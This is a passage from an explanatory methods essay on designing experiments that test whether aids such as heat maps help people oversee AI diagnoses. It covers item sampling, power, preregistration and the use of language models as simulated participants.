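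Researchers rarely know the spread in advance, and a pilot study measures it poorly. If ten people per group judged each of the 100 X-rays (2,000 judgements in all) and the true item-by-condition variance was 0.01, the estimate of that variance would have a standard error of about 0.007. Calculating power for several plausible spreads, as in the table, is safer than relying on one pilot estimate.

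Judd and colleagues provide a web application that calculates power for all of their designs. For right-or-wrong answers or unusual layouts, a team can instead simulate the study by generating artificial data with a known effect, running the planned analysis, repeating both steps perhaps a thousand times, and counting how often the result is significant. *Power Analyses*, a set of workshop notes, covers simulations in the programming language R, including designs with both people and items as random effects.

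The team should calculate power separately for AI errors. The pool of 100 contains 30 errors, and each person sees three of them. If heat maps make people accept wrong diagnoses 10 percentage points more often, the study has about a 93% chance of detecting the effect, but only about a 41% chance if the increase is 5 points. A team that cares mainly about over-reliance should include more errors or recruit more people.

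Letting each person work in both conditions would help further. If all 600 people judged five X-rays with heat maps and five without, differences in ability would cancel out, and power would rise from 82% to about 90%, assuming the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points. However, heat maps may teach people what to look for, which could improve their later unaided judgements and hide part of the benefit.

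### Fix the analysis in advance and report every item

A preregistration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. It should include the random effects, because a team that chooses them afterwards could pick whichever model gives a significant result. For the main design above, the model needs a random intercept for people, and a random intercept and a random slope for X-rays. In the notation of lme4, a widely used R package, it is

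correct ~ condition + set + (1 | person) + (1 + condition | xray)

The plan should also list, in order, the terms the team will drop if the model fails to converge. The item slope is still necessary with a large pool. If the true average effect were zero, a by-participant test would give a false positive about 10% of the time with the pool of 100, compared with 42% with the shared ten.

After the study, the team should publish a stimulus plot, the estimated variance components and every person's answer to every item. The main study would estimate the spread in the effect far better than a pilot could, and the next team could use that estimate for planning. If the true spread is 10 points, its 95% interval for the spread would run from roughly 6 to 13 points.

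A large pool of X-rays gives a better estimate of the average effect and of how much effects vary, but a worse estimate for any particular X-ray. With 30 people per group judging each X-ray, the effect on a single X-ray has a standard error of about 12 points, compared with about 4 points with 300 people per group. If some X-rays appear to show serious harm, the team can test those again with new people. It can't rely on the first results for them, because the worst results in any study are partly due to chance.

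### Fatigue, expensive items and scarce experts

Giving people different subsets also limits fatigue. Statisticians call this planned missingness, because the researchers decide in advance which answers not to collect. In the X-ray study, 90% of the possible person and X-ray pairs would be missing. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* reports simulations in which two common ways of fitting mixed-effects models gave reliable estimates and adequate power even when a substantial share of answers was missing by design.

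Answers missing by chance do not bias a study's result, but answers missing because participants dropped out can. For example, if participants who read X-rays without heat maps quit when the images get hard, the remaining answers may make that group look better than it is.

How many items a team should use also depends on what they cost. Let C be the cost of preparing one item, c the cost of one judgement, and L the number of items each person judges. Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives the best number of people per group for each item:

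**√[(C/c) × (V(residual) + L × V(person)) / V(item-by-condition)]**

With the variances above and ten items per person, the best number of people per group to judge each X-ray is √(30 × C/c). If preparing an X-ray costs as much as one judgement, the best number is five or six. If it costs as much as 30 judgements, the best number is 30, as in the pool of 100. Having 300 people per group judge each X-ray would be best only if preparing an X-ray cost as much as 3,000 judgements, which is $600 at 20 cents a judgement.

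Debates between people can be expensive because each one takes two debaters' time. If preparing a question with its transcripts cost as much as ten judgements, the same formula would give about 17 judges per condition for each question. When AI systems write the debates, the transcripts cost almost nothing, so it is better to use many debates with a few judges each. Using at least two transcripts for some questions would show how much debate quality varies by chance.

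Finding AI errors is expensive when experts have to label the cases. To find 30 errors by an AI that is right 95% of the time, experts would have to label about 600 randomly chosen cases. A cheaper option is to label every case on which the AI had low confidence, plus a random tenth of the rest, and give each case from that tenth ten times the weight. This keeps some confident errors in the sample, though a few heavily weighted cases make the estimate less precise.

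Some studies have the opposite problem, with plenty of items but few qualified people. Judd and colleagues note that having too few people limits power just as having too few items does. Suppose eight specialists each judge cases in both conditions, and the benefit varies between specialists with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error of the average benefit for specialists in general can't fall below 5/√8, or about 1.8 points. A correct test would detect an average benefit of 5 points about 68% of the time. With fewer than about four experts, the conclusion should cover only those experts, as in reader studies.

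### What a small study can claim

A team that can afford only ten X-rays can still learn something useful. It can show that heat maps are able to help, or disprove the claim that they always do. It can also find problems with the instructions before a larger study. For the invented heat-map study, an honest summary would be:

"On these ten chest X-rays, people who saw this model's heat maps were right 6 percentage points more often than people who did not (95% interval 2 to 10). The study does not establish how large the difference would be on other X-rays."

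The second sentence belongs in the abstract. Almaatouq and colleagues observe that researchers may discuss such limits near the end of a paper but typically leave them out of the title, abstract and introduction. A small study that finds no significant difference should also report the interval for the effect on other X-rays. This interval will often be too wide to rule out a large benefit or harm.

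### Tell participants what counts as a good decision

Even a large sample of items can mislead if participants have to guess what the researchers want. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, define a decision problem by four parts:

- an uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has pneumonia;
- how the information shown relates to that fact, for example how often the AI is right;
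- the answers a participant can give;
- a rule for scoring them.

Researchers who want to call participants' decisions flawed must give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best answer. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that called participants' decisions flawed, only 10 (26%) gave them enough information in at least one condition.

Participants have more need to know how accurate the AI is when a study adds extra AI errors. Suppose they assume that the AI is right 95% of the time, but the team has chosen X-rays on which it is right 70% of the time. Someone who follows nearly all of its advice may be acting sensibly on a false belief that the team could have corrected. The team should tell participants that about three in ten of the AI's diagnoses are wrong, or show them a representative set of practice cases with the answers.

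Researchers need to state their scoring rule and use the same rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers. Suppose missing pneumonia is four times as bad as a false alarm. The best answer is then "pneumonia" whenever its probability is above 20%, but a doctor who answers this way will seem inaccurate if the researchers simply count correct answers.

Some researchers leave out these details to make a study more realistic, since real users also rely on their own assumptions. In a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, Jessica Hullman replies that people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than at work, so they may not make the same assumptions in both. In real oversight, however, nobody may know how often the AI is wrong. Researchers can still study how people behave without that information, but they can't call the behaviour irrational.

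Hullman's post also separates several reasons for a poor decision: a person may start with wrong beliefs, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose a bad action despite drawing the right conclusion. These distinctions could help explain why effects differ between items. A heat map might fail on one X-ray because people misread it, and on another because they read it correctly but give it too much weight.

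### Experiments that vary many features at once

Even a perfect sample of X-rays covers only one task and one AI model. If the benefit varies between AI models with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier examples, the design with 100 X-rays has a standard error of about 5.3 points when used to estimate the benefit for AI models in general. Dividing the same X-rays among five models would lower the standard error to about 2.8 points.

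Almaatouq and colleagues propose what they call integrative experiments. Researchers list every feature that might change the result, such as the task, the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation, the time limit and the participants' expertise. Each combination of features is one possible experiment. They run a sample of these experiments, build a model that predicts the results, and test its predictions on combinations they have not tried.

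Eight yes-or-no features give 256 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Researchers can therefore test a random sample, or use a statistical model to select the next combinations by how much each is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 7,100 people. Participants played in groups, and each member decided how much money to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund and divided it equally, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each person did best by keeping their own money. In half the games, people could also pay to punish others.

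The team varied 14 features of the games. It first ran 320 conditions once each, because on a fixed budget researchers learn more from many different conditions than from repeating a few. The pool of 100 X-rays follows the same logic. The team then tested its predictions on 40 new conditions, with 8 to 12 games each.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of people's money in the first wave. But its effect on the group's earnings, after the costs of punishment, ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss in that wave, and from a 29% improvement to a 44% loss in the second. These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because each is the highest or lowest of 20 noisy estimates, and only about a third of the variation reflected real differences. Still, the team's models predicted the results of new experiments better than laypeople and experts did. Whether players could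 communicate was the most useful feature for prediction.

Researchers can't be sure they have listed every feature that matters, and Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that two experiments with the same listed features could still give different results. An evenly spread sample may also include many combinations of features that rarely occur in practice. In the commentary *Representative design*, Holleman presents a more realistic alternative, Brunswik's approach of sampling situations as they naturally occur. That approach suits a hospital that wants to know the average effect on its own patients. Varying features systematically is better for finding where an oversight method fails, since the most dangerous combinations may be rare in ordinary use.

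### Can simulated participants screen the items?

Using language models to simulate participants costs much less than recruiting people, which makes it an attractive way to choose among thousands of possible items. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models on adaptations of five studies of AI explanations, checking whether the models ranked the conditions in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, and every model's overall average was positive.

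This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Three of the five comparisons had only three conditions each. With three conditions, a correlation of 0.5 means one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and a random ranking gives a positive correlation half the time. The analysis also treated the human rankings as certain, although in one study people's accuracy in the three conditions was 59%, 61% and 64%. Kenny and colleagues warn that rankings can be fragile when the differences between conditions are small.

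More importantly, they compared types of explanation rather than individual items. A model might correctly predict that examples help more than heat maps on average but fail to predict which X-rays will confuse people. In one text task, the models were so accurate without explanations that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. A model that accurate would be a poor guide to which cases people need help with.

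Simulations also produce effects that people do not show. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss a comparison based on 156 experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The two figures may come from different models. If one model had both rates, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence of a real one.

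In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) used simulated people to repeat 45 published marketing studies. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects and 68% of all effects, including interactions. They ran on a model from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The lead author's company, Viewpoints AI, has an interest in the method. The simulated results could change when the team varied the materials of one study. This suggests a more modest use for simulations, which is to find features of items that might matter and use them to define strata.

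The most dangerous use of a simulation would be to drop the items on which it shows no benefit. This screening achieves nothing unless the simulation has some predictive value, in which case it biases the study in favour of the explanation, as picking the ten most favourable X-rays would. A safer approach is to sort the items into groups by predicted effect and draw at random from every group, including those where the simulation predicts harm. The sample then stays representative even if the predictions are worthless, provided that the analysis weights each group by its share of the sampling frame.

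Hullman and colleagues recommend simulations for exploring ideas and choosing designs, but not as a substitute for people in confirmatory research. Researchers who want to include simulated answers in an estimate can collect human answers for some of the same cases and correct for the difference. For example, a model could predict how a heat map affects people's judgments of each of 1,000 X-rays, while people judge a random 100 of them. The researchers would then adjust the average prediction by the average difference between the predictions and the human results on those 100.

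The gain depends on how well the predictions correlate with the true effects. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the power of the study with 100 X-rays from about 82% to 85%, while a correlation of zero would give no gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people and the noise in their answers, which better predictions about items cannot reduce.

### A checklist for readers and reviewers

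Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, note that researchers have not widely adopted reporting forms they must fill in by hand, so this list is short. A reader can usually answer most of the questions from a paper's methods section.

1. Which people, items, tasks and AI models does the main conclusion cover, and did the researchers sample more than one of each?
2. How many distinct items did the study use, and on how many was the AI wrong?
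3. How did the researchers choose the items, and did they know beforehand which ones favoured the explanation or oversight method?
4. Did each item appear in every condition? If not, does the analysis allow for differences in difficulty?
5. Does the analysis let the effect of the condition differ between items? A random intercept for items does not do this.
6. Did the power calculation include the number of items and a plausible spread in the effect?
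7. Did participants know how often the AI was wrong and how the researchers would score their answers?
8. Does the paper report the result for every item, and can other researchers obtain the individual answers?
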